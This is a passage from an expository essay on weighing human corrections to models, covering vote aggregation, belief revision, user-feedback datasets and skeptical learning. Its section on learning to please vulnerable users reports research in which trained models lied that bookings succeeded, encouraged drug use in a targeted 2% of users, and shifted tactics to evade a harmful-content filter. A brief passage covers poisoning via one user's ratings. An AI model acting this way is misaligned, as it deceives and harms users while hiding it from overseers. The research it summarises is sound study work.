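10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The factor 10 is the number of ways to choose which three testers are right, and 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. The group is right about 84% of the time, much more often than any one member.

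The gain from taking a majority vote depends on the testers making independent mistakes. Suppose a misleading line in the instructions sends all five testers to the wrong answer on a quarter of the cases. On the rest, each is independently right about 93% of the time, so each tester's overall accuracy is still 70%. The majority is then right about 75% of the time, and adding more testers can't raise its accuracy above 75%. If all five make exactly the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one tester alone.

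Real annotators fall somewhere in between. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, used six datasets for which experts had confirmed the true labels:

| Task | Labels per item | Average annotator's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar animals apart | 5.0 | 65.6% | 80.8% |
| Naming a genre of music | 4.2 | 73.3% | 69.7% |
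| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 10.0 | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 5.6 | 77.1% | 88.5% |
| Labelling small photographs, many annotators | 51.4 | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Labelling small photographs, few annotators | 3.0 | 82.1% | 91.2% |

For the film reviews, a vote among five independent annotators of average accuracy would have been about 92% accurate, not far above the actual 88.5%. For the sentence pairs, a vote among ten would have been about 99% accurate. The actual vote was ten points lower, probably because some pairs misled many people at once. On music, the vote was less accurate than the average annotator. Some annotators labelled far more pieces than others but counted equally in that average, so a few weak annotators who labelled many pieces may have lowered the vote's accuracy.

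### Estimating each tester's errors

A majority vote gives a careless tester as much weight as a careful one. Statisticians have long used a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to estimate the true classes and each tester's error rates together, without an answer key.

1. Guess the true class of every case, usually by majority vote.
2. For each tester, use these guesses to estimate a confusion matrix, a table of how often she says class j when the true class is k.
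3. Use the confusion matrices to work out afresh how probable each class is for each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a 2026 paper, gives the formulas. Let π<sub>k</sub> be the estimated share of cases in class k, and let θ<sub>m</sub>(j, k) be the entry in tester m's matrix for saying j when the truth is k. If tester m said z<sub>m</sub> about a case, step 3 is

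P(true class is k) ∝ π<sub>k</sub> × θ<sub>1</sub>(z<sub>1</sub>, k) × θ<sub>2</sub>(z<sub>2</sub>, k) × …

Suppose that half of all messages are junk and that three testers disagree about one message. The tester who calls it junk is right 90% of the time about both kinds of message. The two who call it genuine are right 60% of the time. The score for junk is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072, and the score for genuine is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the message is junk is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 80%, even though two of the three testers called it genuine.

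*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, also from 2026, reports a test with simulated votes. Dawid and Skene's method recovered the true label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority voting. With no adversarial annotators in the pool, the lead shrank to between 3 and 3.5 points. A simpler scheme that gave each annotator one overall weight barely improved on majority voting. But the simulated annotators voted independently, which suits Dawid and Skene's method best.

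The method also needs enough answers from each person. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) found that a plain majority vote beat a rule that used each annotator's estimated error rates on a set of online comments. They think this happened because the annotators were already reliable and many had labelled only a few comments. A small group of expert testers might well be in the same position.

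Shared errors are a more serious problem. The formula multiplies the testers' error rates as if they erred independently, and without an answer key, a tester's estimated reliability depends mainly on how well they agree with the others. If eight testers out of ten share a mistake, the two who are right will look unreliable, and their answers will get less weight on other cases too.

A set of checked answers helps. The creators of *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for models that process sound and video, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used it to set each annotator's initial error rates. Their in-house experts had no such history, so the creators gave them the equivalent of 50 correct answers in advance. The trusted subset does the job of the protected data rules, except that people really have checked it. The 50 imaginary answers are a judgement about whom to believe, made before any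 evidence has come in. (Neither this method nor voting weighs a tester's word against the model's own confidence, as some systems of trust by track record do.)

### Disagreements with no right answer

Logicians have a method for combining sources called belief merging. *Exploring the rationality of some syntactic merging operators (extended version)* (2012) explains that merging applies when no source takes strict precedence, while revision combines two pieces of information when one has priority. An integrity constraint states what the merged base must satisfy regardless of what the sources contain, and protected data rules could serve as one. *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009) describes Konieczny and Pino Pérez's framework, in which merging pools the sources if they agree with each other and with the constraint. When two sources disagree, merging does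 not prefer either.

If one tester puts (0,0,1) in class 1 and another puts it in class 3, the operator can record "class 1 or class 3". This preserves their agreement that the class is not 2, which a vote would discard. *A Principled Analysis of Merging Operations in Possibilistic Logic* (2013) also describes majority merging operators, under which any view prevails if enough sources repeat it. The operator still has to decide whether to treat the model as one more source, counted once alongside the testers, or as a constraint that always overrides them.

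Testers sometimes disagree because their preferences differ. Two testers may agree on what a newsletter says and who sent it, but only one wants it in the inbox. In that case, Dawid and Skene's method has no true class to find. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They expect this to produce fairer systems that more people will accept, and they warn that developers who improvise will repeat old mistakes.

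Their paper includes an example with 23 voters. Suppose they are testers who rank three answers from a chatbot, X, Y and Z. From best to worst, 4 of them say XYZ, 4 say XZY, 9 say YZX, 4 say ZXY and 2 say ZYX. Three well-known rules pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Z wins with 25 points, against 24 for Y and 20 for X.
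- Instant runoff drops Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11.
- Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is a cycle. The ranked-pairs rule ignores the narrowest of these majorities, the one for X over Y, and Y comes out on top.

Social choice theory helps developers see that they are choosing among these rules and what each rule gives up, but it does not establish which is right. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it follows one person's ranking.

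Developers of language models often make this choice without noticing. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, analyse the common practice of asking people which of two answers they prefer and fitting a score r to their choices. The usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ at

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(y) − r(y′))</sup>)

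This treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the fitted scores rank the answers exactly as a Borda count would. If developers first replace each set of votes with the majority's choice, the scores instead follow Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. A split of 51 to 49 then has the same effect as 99 to 1.

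Voting theory applies only partly to model training, because a trained model must also score answers that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple scoring model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other, a failure that every standard voting rule avoids. They also explain that operators should ask each person for more than one comparison, because with only one it is impossible to distinguish an indifferent group from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough.

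There is no formula for deciding whose preferences should count. OpenAI faced this question in 2025, when test users liked a new model that some expert testers had doubts about.

### Who loses when the operator trims a rule

Rago and Martinez themselves raise the hardest problem for the balanced stance, which is that accepting only part of a rule can introduce bias. For example, a rule meant for a whole population might be accepted only for an ethnic minority.

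The reverse can happen just as easily, and protecting the data rules makes it likely. Suppose a lender is evaluating a loan-approval model, and a tester enters the rule "approve everyone with a steady income and no missed payments". The model already approves most such people, but it has refused several from an ethnic minority, and those refusals are now data rules. An operator who protects them must narrow the tester's rule until it no longer covers these applicants, so the model continues to refuse the people who needed the correction.

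When the record has priority, selective revision keeps the parts of a correction that match the model's record or that the record doesn't cover, and drops the parts that conflict with it. If the model's errors fall mainly on one group, the dropped parts will too. If the operator lists exceptions individually, only applicants on record are excluded from the correction. A broader exception, such as a postcode, would also exclude future applicants from the same neighbourhood.

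Relative success would rule out such partial acceptance, but as long as the refusals stay protected, the operator would then have to reject the whole rule, which does nothing for the applicants the model refused. A better safeguard is to compare the people the tester's rule covers with those the trimmed version covers. If the people left out are mostly from one group, someone should recheck the data rules that forced the trimming.

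Voting can itself add bias. Singer and colleagues showed that when a few annotators lean the same way, a majority vote can widen the gap between two groups in how often each receives a particular label. Suppose each of five testers independently marks 60% of one group's applications as risky and 40% of another's, a gap of 20 percentage points. A majority of the five will mark about 68% of the first group's applications and 32% of the second's, a gap of about 36.5 points. In a simulation by Singer and colleagues, in which most annotators were competent, majority voting amplified bias when there were fewer than 15 annotators.

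Their remedy, FairCrowd, shifts each group's threshold for counting the combined votes as a yes, but only as far as needed to keep the gap below a chosen limit. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, though the accuracy of a majority vote barely fell on one dataset, in which people had predicted whether defendants would reoffend. FairCrowd equalises how often the two groups receive a yes, but it cannot check whether the labels are right.

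It also doesn't help testers who are in a minority. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that methods for estimating annotators' ability may underrate people who hold valid views that most others don't share. If two testers out of ten speak a dialect in which a certain phrase is friendly, the other eight may mark it as abusive. A majority vote overrules the two on that phrase, and Dawid and Skene's method may then give their votes less weight on other phrases. An operator who keeps the individual votes as well as the result can at least see that the same people are repeatedly outvoted.

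### Do people expect a minimal change?

The scheme assumes that an operator should change as little as possible. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou et al., 2025), Rago and Martinez later helped test whether people revise their own beliefs that way. Participants received a general rule and a fact, then news that contradicted what the two implied. One rule was that worried people find it difficult to concentrate.

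In the first experiment, 62 people explained the contradiction in their own words. Of the explanations that the researchers could classify, 83% implied changing the general rule, for example by saying that some people cope well with worry, and 17% implied that the fact was wrong. In the second experiment, 60 new participants received such an explanation from a source described as trustworthy and then revised the statements. Of their revisions, 86% changed the general rule. The third experiment replaced the general rules with several specific instances so that the researchers could count changes. Participants changed more than they needed to in 67% of cases. In the simplest problems, where one change would have been enough, they made an average of 2.14.

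Vasileiou and colleagues call all of these broader revisions "non-minimal", but only their third experiment shows people making more changes than consistency required. Those participants had also received an explanation that gave them reason to doubt several statements at once. In the first two experiments, the researchers counted giving up a rule as a bigger change than giving up a fact because a rule implies more. Kernel revision, one of the standard procedures, treats the two as equally acceptable.

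The participants' preference for keeping facts and changing rules fits the balanced stance well, in which the operator protects the data rules and narrows the explanation rules. The size of the changes fits less well. After correction B, the operator makes a single exception to the rule that excludes class 3, but a tester who thinks like these participants might have expected the operator to rethink the rule.

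But the participants were revising their own beliefs, and the researchers meant them to accept the new information. People who correct a model may want something else. In the email study by Stumpf and colleagues, people complained both that a correction moved too many messages and that the program learned too little. The same correction can come from someone who has spotted one odd case or from someone who thinks the whole rule is wrong, and the operator cannot distinguish the two unless it is given a reason. Rago and Martinez note that Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari already proposed a belief revision operator in 2002 that takes new information together with a supporting explanation.

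## The sceptical stance: the deployed model keeps what it knows

Before release, an operator can ask a tester why she made a correction, but after release most corrections come from strangers, and the operator often knows only which button they pressed. Some of these strangers are experts, some have misread the question, and a few may want to do damage.

An operator can be sceptical without thinking badly of these people. When a model is very accurate, most corrections to it are wrong, even if the people who make them are usually right. Suppose that the released spam filter classifies 98% of messages correctly, that users classify 90% correctly, and that their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 messages that users check:

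- the filter is wrong and the user is right about 20 × 0.9 = 18;
- the filter is right and the user is wrong about 980 × 0.1 = 98.

Users will therefore enter 116 corrections, of which only 16% are right. During development, however, if an early version of the filter is right 70% of the time and its developer is right 95% of the time, 285 of her 320 corrections, or 89%, are right.

The argument works only if the model is accurate. If the released filter were right 80% of the time, 69% of the same users' corrections would be right. Real users' corrections may also be more accurate than these figures, since users don't check messages at random and are most likely to notice obvious mistakes. A released model can still be inaccurate, so an operator who relies on this argument has to measure the model's accuracy on the kind of case in dispute.

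When the operator of a shared model wrongly accepts a correction, the new error also reaches every user, including those for whom the model was working well. Wrongly refusing a correction leaves the people with that problem no worse off than before, although they may already have been badly off.

Some people will also have acted on the model's earlier answers and explanations. A lender may have told an applicant that the model turned her down because of missed payments. If someone else's correction changes that rule a week later, she may spend months fixing a problem that no longer affects the decision. Rago and Martinez suggest protecting rules the system has already given to users, partly for legal reasons.

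### Ways of refusing a correction

Logicians have several methods for refusing new information. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of belief change, describes applying them to finite bases as a step towards more realistic methods that programmers can implement.

David Makinson proposed one of them, screened revision, in 1997. The operator chooses a protected core P, which is a set of rules that no correction may change:

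- if r conflicts with nothing in P, then K ∘ r is K \* r, carried out so that every rule in P survives;
- otherwise, K ∘ r = K.

The core might contain the data rules, the explanations that users have already seen, or the whole base. Semi-revision, which Sven Ove Hansson proposed in the same year, has no fixed core. It adds the correction to the base and then removes rules, possibly including the correction itself, until no conflicts remain.

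In 2001, Hansson, Fermé, Cantwell and Falappa proposed credibility-limited revision. Here the operator decides which corrections are credible, given the current base, and calls the set of them C:

- if r is in C, then K ∘ r = K \* r;
- otherwise, K ∘ r = K.

Screened revision in effect counts a correction as credible when it agrees with the core. Hansson and his co-authors considered the condition that anything that follows from a credible claim must also be credible. Booth and Varzinczak (2026) reject this condition in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*. In their example, a man says that his five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today, which is hard to believe. It becomes believable if he adds that the King visited a local school today. But the longer story implies that the lunch happened, so under the condition, anyone who finds the longer story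 credible should have found the lunch credible from the start.

Booth and Varzinczak define revision methods that can refuse a claim at first and accept it once it comes with an explanation. Nicolas Schwind had already dropped the condition in 2025, but he assumed that if an added detail makes a credible story incredible, no further detail can make it credible again. Booth and Varzinczak disagree. It may be hard to believe that Bob had lunch and dinner with the prime minister on the same day, but it is easier to believe if they planned the dinner over lunch.

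This suggests putting a box for reasons next to the correction button. An operator might ignore a user who says that a request for payment into a new bank account is genuine, but believe her if she adds that the supplier phoned to announce the change. But a fraudster can invent a phone call, and a story only has to be credible to persuade the operator, so somebody still has to check whether it is true.

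Credibility-limited revision also keeps no record of the corrections it rejects. A rejection leaves the base unchanged, so the operator will reject the same correction again, however many users make it. For feedback that keeps arriving, Rago and Martinez suggest studying what Konieczny and Pino Pérez called improvement operators in 2008. With these operators, each repetition of a claim makes it more plausible, until it eventually becomes one of the system's beliefs.

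### Conditions that a credulous operator also meets

The postulate of weak inclusion, which Rago and Martinez choose for deployment, limits the side effects of accepting a correction. Resina and colleagues introduced it in their work on selective revision:

if r ∈ K \* r, then K \* r ⊆ K ∪ {r}.

An operator who accepts a whole correction therefore can't also add a rewritten version of an explanation users have already seen. But after release the operator will often accept only part of a correction. In that case r is not in the new base, and weak inclusion imposes no limit. Rago and Martinez sketch a stricter version that also covers partial acceptance. It requires K \* r ⊆ K ∪ A, where r enforces every rule in A, so any new rule must be the correction or a weaker version of it.

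Neither version requires the operator to keep existing knowledge that conflicts with a correction, because both restrict only what the operator adds. An operator that deletes old rules to make room for every correction, as in development, fully satisfies success and inclusion, so it also satisfies the weaker forms that Rago and Martinez list for deployment. The other three postulates are the same at every stage, so this completely credulous operator meets every postulate in the sceptical column of their table.

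Rago and Martinez say only informally that existing knowledge should have priority in deployment. The obvious way to formalise this is to add the condition K ⊆ K \* r, which means that every old rule survives.

### A guess protected as firmly as a fact

What happens to the three corrections to the small classifier depends on which rules the operator protects and whether the operator may accept part of a correction.

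| Protected rules | Partial acceptance | A: (1,1,1) is in class 2 | B: (0,0,1) is in class 3 | C: every case without feature 1 is in class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| All | Yes | Refused | Refused | Accepted except for (0,1,1) |
| Data rules | No | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| Data rules | Yes | Refused | Accepted | Accepted except for (0,1,1) |

Protecting all the rules and allowing partial acceptance comes closest to the sceptical stance that Rago and Martinez describe. The last row is the balanced stance with protected data rules.

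The sceptical operator refuses B because of the explanation rule that excludes class 3. Nobody has recorded the classifier's output for (0,0,1), and the user who made the correction may be the first person to look at it. The operator nevertheless treats the rule's prediction for (0,0,1) as an observation.

Accepting part of B would be worse than rejecting all of it. B implies that (0,0,1) is not in class 2, and this weaker claim does not conflict with any rule in the base. But the base already excludes class 3 for this case, so adding "not class 2" would leave only class 1. The system would then have used the user's correction to conclude class 1, which she had ruled out by saying class 3.

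With C, partial acceptance works as intended, as it did under the balanced stance. Aravanis and Koutras define a class of methods that must accept the most informative credible part of what they receive. Their theory is about reports of a changed world, but a similar condition would be useful for corrections. Without it, an operator could count as partly accepting a correction when the part it accepted was already in the base. The most informative credible part of C is the rule for all cases except (0,1,1).

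This outcome is still odd. Trimming raises C's score from one half to 1 because the only known case it still covers is one it gets right. Any rule will get a perfect score if the operator removes its known mistakes and at least one known success remains. The trimmed rule also covers (0,0,0) and (0,0,1), for which there is no more evidence than before. The operator has therefore accepted a sweeping claim from someone who was wrong about half of the cases that could be checked, after refusing a specific claim about (0,0,1) from someone who may have examined it.

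The trimmed rule then counts as existing knowledge. If another user says that (0,0,0) is in class 2, the operator must reject this feedback. As with the testers, the first person to give feedback on an unseen case blocks anyone who disagrees later, and a deployed system receives feedback continually.

An operator who protected only the data rules would accept B, but would be barely more sceptical than a balanced operator. *Credible Information, Allowable Information and Belief Revision* (2019) describes a middle course between believing information and rejecting it, which is to treat it as "allowable". An agent who receives allowable information stops believing the opposite, but doesn't adopt the new claim.

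If the operator treats B as allowable, the explanation rule no longer applies to (0,0,1), and the base no longer assigns that case a class. The operator can then have someone check the case. A stranger could still erase a guess this way, but couldn't replace it with another. The data rules would be safe if the operator never treated a contradiction of them as allowable. This seems a better response to B than accepting or refusing it.

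### What deployed users' feedback is like

The sceptical stance assumes that feedback from users of a deployed model is worse than what the model has already learned. Researchers have tested part of this assumption on recorded conversations with chatbots, in which users often comment on an answer without being asked.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS users were mostly trying out and comparing models, while WildChat users had free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. The researchers counted praise as positive feedback. Negative feedback included complaints, corrections, rephrased requests and requests for something the answer had left out.

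They labelled 108 conversations by hand and found feedback in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message on, 109 of 111 messages in the two collections contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found much less in the same WildChat data. A language model labelled 82% of 10,000 follow-up messages as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. The researchers checked 200 of the messages by hand. About 14% of the neutral ones were follow-up questions related to the previous answer, and the rest were new requests.

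Differing definitions can't explain the whole gap. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request as a complaint, but even if every related follow-up question counted as feedback, the share in the larger sample would rise only to about 30%. The hand-labelled sample contained just 34 WildChat conversations, many of them long, and people probably write more messages when they are unhappy with the answers. The larger sample is likely closer to what an operator would see.

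### Praise for the wrong answers

A user's praise shows that she liked the answer, but that is not always a reason to give more answers like it. Liu and colleagues found that, in both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. They read the praised exchanges and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many users were trying to get round the model's safety training and used praise to encourage the model.

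The difference was small, and the researchers relied on an automatic classifier to find the feedback. In the hand-labelled conversations, the classifier found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The collections also differed. The praised requests in WildChat were clearer and more demanding than average, which suggests people there were often praising a good answer to a difficult question.

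The complaints look more useful than the praise. Most were about poor answers. An operator would have good reason to ignore the complaints if most were about refusals, but refusals made up about 2.5% of answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, with this feedback. One method rewarded answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had complained about. In two other methods, a stronger model wrote new answers to the requests that had led to complaints, either without seeing the complaint or with the complaint as a guide. These are the results with WildChat data on two tests, MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones:

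| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as rewards | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers, complaint not shown | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, guided by the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved the answers to short questions but worsened the answers to long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder test contains clear and complete requests. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. A complaint that a chart has no label on one axis may be valid in one conversation but, like correction C, a poor rule for charts in general.

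### What careful filtering recovers

Peng and colleagues got more useful feedback from WildChat by being selective. Their pipeline sorted follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction and treated a message as neutral unless there was strong evidence otherwise. When a user clearly approved of an answer, the pipeline also gave a positive label to neutral exchanges on the same topic up to two turns away, to capture unstated approval. This added about 12,310 positive examples. The researchers checked 20 of them and judged 90% to be correctly labelled.

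They then looked for complaints about correct refusals and relabelled 572 of them. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 examples. They used these to train a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn to produce better ones.

The result was competitive with eight reward models trained on paired comparisons of answers. On the hardest part of one test, where an answer's style can mislead, the larger version chose the better answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight. On another test, it scored lower than seven of them. When Peng and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, that model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Feedback from users of a deployed model is therefore very informative once it has been filtered.

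The 572 relabelled complaints were only 0.3% of the examples, but with them the smaller reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time when refusing was right, compared with 28.5% without the relabelling. The relabelling also reduced the model's accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%. An operator who discounts complaints about refusals may end up with a model that refuses too much.

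Peng and colleagues also compared datasets of equal size, one of which came from ten times as many users as the other. The reward model trained on the larger group's feedback was consistently better. This counts against one of Rago and Martinez's reasons for scepticism, that the group of users is large. A larger group includes more people who are wrong, but they are less likely to make the same mistake.

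However, these users were talking to a chatbot and had little reason to think that a complaint would change it for everyone. Some of them might have complained differently if they had known it would.

### Learning to please vulnerable users

Even sincere feedback can teach a model to do harm, because a chatbot can influence the person who rates it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The training ran over several rounds, each using ratings of the latest version's answers.

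In one setting, users discussed personal problems, such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave the model good ratings when it encouraged them. It learned to do so within a few rounds. In another, users asked the model to book tickets, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to say that it had made the booking.

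Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first experiment with only 2% of users rewarding this. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and behaved badly only towards them. At first this information included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those hints.

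This is difficult for an operator to detect. An average over all users would look fine, since the model treated 98% of them properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Asking whether each rating was sincere wouldn't help, because these users really did like the answers. The postulates for revising a rule base offer no protection either, since they treat each correction as given, even if the model's own behaviour produced it.

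Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to detect.

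The experiment shows what a model can learn from ratings of this kind, but not how often real users give them. No real people took part, and the researchers instructed some of the simulated users to reward bad advice. They admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in the largest model they tested, which had 27 billion parameters. The experiment does not cover what happened when companies trained production systems on signals from real users.

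### Users who want to do harm

Some users may rate answers dishonestly to change the model. In a laboratory test, researchers showed that a single ordinary user's ratings can plant false claims in a language model. The 572 relabelled complaints in WildChat were probably sincere, but they show how much a very small share of the data can matter when it all pushes the model in the same direction.

A protected core would stop such a user from overturning anything inside it, but not from filling gaps in what the model knows. The operator could require several users to make the same claim before accepting it, which would also give the system the memory that credibility-limited revision lacks. This is a good defence against one person with one account but a much weaker one against a person with a thousand accounts, so the operator also needs some evidence that the accounts belong to different people.

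## The alternative of trusting a source by its track record

An operator who can tell accounts apart can also record how often each one has been right. The operator could then weight each correction by how reliable the person and the model have been on that kind of case, whatever stage the system has reached. Under this policy, the operator of the hospital's classifier would usually follow its one specialist, even after release. Corrections from a careless developer would count for less than they do under the three-stance scheme.

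### Weighing a correction by the odds

Bayes' theorem gives the simplest version of this policy. Suppose the spam filter is 90% sure that a message is junk, and that it is right about nine in ten such messages. The odds in favour of junk are 9 to 1. A user who is right 80% of the time about both kinds of message then marks it as genuine. She is four times as likely to do this if the message really is genuine, so the operator divides the odds by 4:

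9 / 4 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 69%

The message is still more likely to be junk. If a second, equally reliable user independently makes the same correction, the odds that the message is junk fall to 0.56 and the probability to 36%, so the filter accepts the correction. A filter that starts at a 99% probability of junk accepts it only after the fourth such correction.

| Filter's confidence at the start | After one correction | After two | After three | After four |
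|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 90% | 69% | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| 99% | 96% | 86% | 61% | 28% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 98% | 94% | 80% |

For a filter with confidence c and users with reliability u, the odds after n independent corrections are

c / (1 − c) × ((1 − u) / u)<sup>n</sup>

With two classes, a single correction overrides the model's answer exactly when u is greater than c. The same formula therefore makes a weak model easy to correct and a strong one hard to correct. With the figures from the argument for scepticism, the early filter's answer has a probability of 11% after one correction from the developer, while the released filter's answer has a probability of 84% after one from a user.

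The formula does not include the stage. Models usually improve between development and release, while the people who correct them are usually less expert after release, so a rule based on the stage will often give the same answer as one based on reliability. The two rules give different answers for the hospital's specialist, and for a released filter that receives a new kind of message it handles badly. In both cases reliability seems the better guide, which suggests that the stage is mostly a proxy for it.

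The stage can still matter because a mistake may do more harm at one stage than at another. If wrongly changing a released model does three times as much harm as wrongly leaving it alone, the operator should wait until the probability that the model is right falls below 25% before changing it. For the filter that starts at 90%, that means waiting for a third correction instead of acting on the second.

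The calculation also assumes that the corrections are independent, which they often aren't. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a simulation in which people repeated an AI model's own reports back to it without adding evidence, and did so more often as the model became more confident. Training models to discount these repeated reports reduced the resulting errors by 65% to 91%. An operator should check that four users aren't repeating one another before counting them as four independent sources.

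Taking logarithms turns the calculation into a weighted vote, in which a source that is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39 and one that is right 99% of the time has a weight of 4.60. The system in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* uses a simpler weighted vote among people and a model. Once the model passes a quality check, it joins the vote with the same starting weight as a person, and the system updates all the weights by the same rule. The paper acknowledges a risk of feedback, because a model that has learned from the group's decisions will tend to agree with the group, so its weight can grow even when the group is wrong.

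### Skeptical learning

A team at the University of Trento built a system that keeps such records and uses them to decide when to question a person's answer, a method that became known as skeptical learning. In *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge*, Zeni, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked students about their behaviour through a phone app and found that the students made many mistakes. The students also differed so much that the researchers considered a single policy for everyone impractical.

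*Skeptical Learning* (Zhang, Zeni and colleagues, 2022) gives the full algorithm. Its app uses a phone's sensors to predict where a student is and how she is travelling, and learns from her answers to regular questions. For each possible label, such as "home", it records how often the model's predictions and the student's answers have each proved right. The model's record starts at 0 and the student's at 1. When she answers a question, the system works as follows.

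1. The model makes its own prediction from the sensor readings.
2. If the prediction and the answer are compatible, such as "on a train" and "in a vehicle", the system accepts the more general one.
3. If they conflict, the system multiplies the model's record on the predicted label by the score the model gives that label now. It compares the result with the student's record multiplied by a threshold, θ.
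4. If the model's figure is no higher than the student's, the system trains the model on her answer.
5. If the model's figure is higher, the system shows her the prediction and asks again. It accepts whatever she replies and updates both records.

The researchers set θ at 0.2, so even a student with a perfect record faced a challenge once the model's figure rose above 0.2.

The system passes through three phases. In training mode, it asks the student to label every case and never contradicts her. It moves to refine mode when the model would have been confident enough to contradict her on more than a fraction θ of the cases so far. In refine mode, it still asks about every case but challenges suspicious answers. It enters regime mode when it would need her help with less than a fraction θ of cases. It then asks for a label only when the model is unsure, and can still challenge her answers.

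This sequence resembles Rago and Martinez's move from credulity to scepticism. But here the system moves on separately for each user, when the model's measured confidence is high enough, regardless of the model's release date.

Skeptical learning is also gentler than the sceptical stance, because the user always has the last word. Zhang and colleagues chose this rule because they assume that users are cooperative, and because they want the system to help users, not replace them. But a user's record falls only when she changes her answer after a challenge. A user who is always wrong and never backs down therefore keeps a perfect record, while the model's record falls each time it is right.

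The 2022 experiment used two weeks of data from 72 students, who answered 17,207 of the 27,111 questions the app sent them. The researchers worked out the students' true locations from building maps, where each phone spent the night and, for some students, Google's location data. Only 21.6% of the students mislabelled 10% or less of their answers, and 27% mislabelled at least a quarter.

The researchers compared skeptical learning with systems that never challenged the student, always challenged her, or discarded every answer that conflicted with the prediction. For students who answered wrongly more than 25% of the time, skeptical learning beat the system that never challenged by up to 0.20 in F1. It came reasonably close to the system that always challenged, while making 13% to 23% as many challenges. For the most accurate students it made little difference.

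The system that discarded conflicting answers gave the worst results for every group of students. It learned only from answers that matched its own predictions, and it ended up predicting "university" or "on the move" far too often. This suggests that the sceptical stance is risky, although a deployed model usually starts with far more knowledge than these small personal ones.

The gain of 0.20 depends on the generous assumption that students always give the true answer when asked again. The researchers had collected the data earlier and couldn't go back to challenge the students, so they simulated those second answers.

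### Better estimates of the model's doubt

The 2019 method could fail badly when the model was overconfident. Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes*, call the method's estimates of confidence in the model and the user "quite crude". It estimated confidence in the model from the number of training examples and the model's reported confidence, and confidence in the user from the number of mistakes the system had already caught. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can be very confident about cases unlike any it has seen. With such a model, the system may never ask about the new cases it most needs to learn from, and may keep challenging a user who is nearly always right.

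Bontempelli and colleagues replaced the forest with Gaussian processes, a type of model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. They also dropped the fixed phases, so the system could be credulous about an unfamiliar place and sceptical about a familiar one on the same day. When the model and the user disagree, the system challenges her with probability

Φ(δ / σ)

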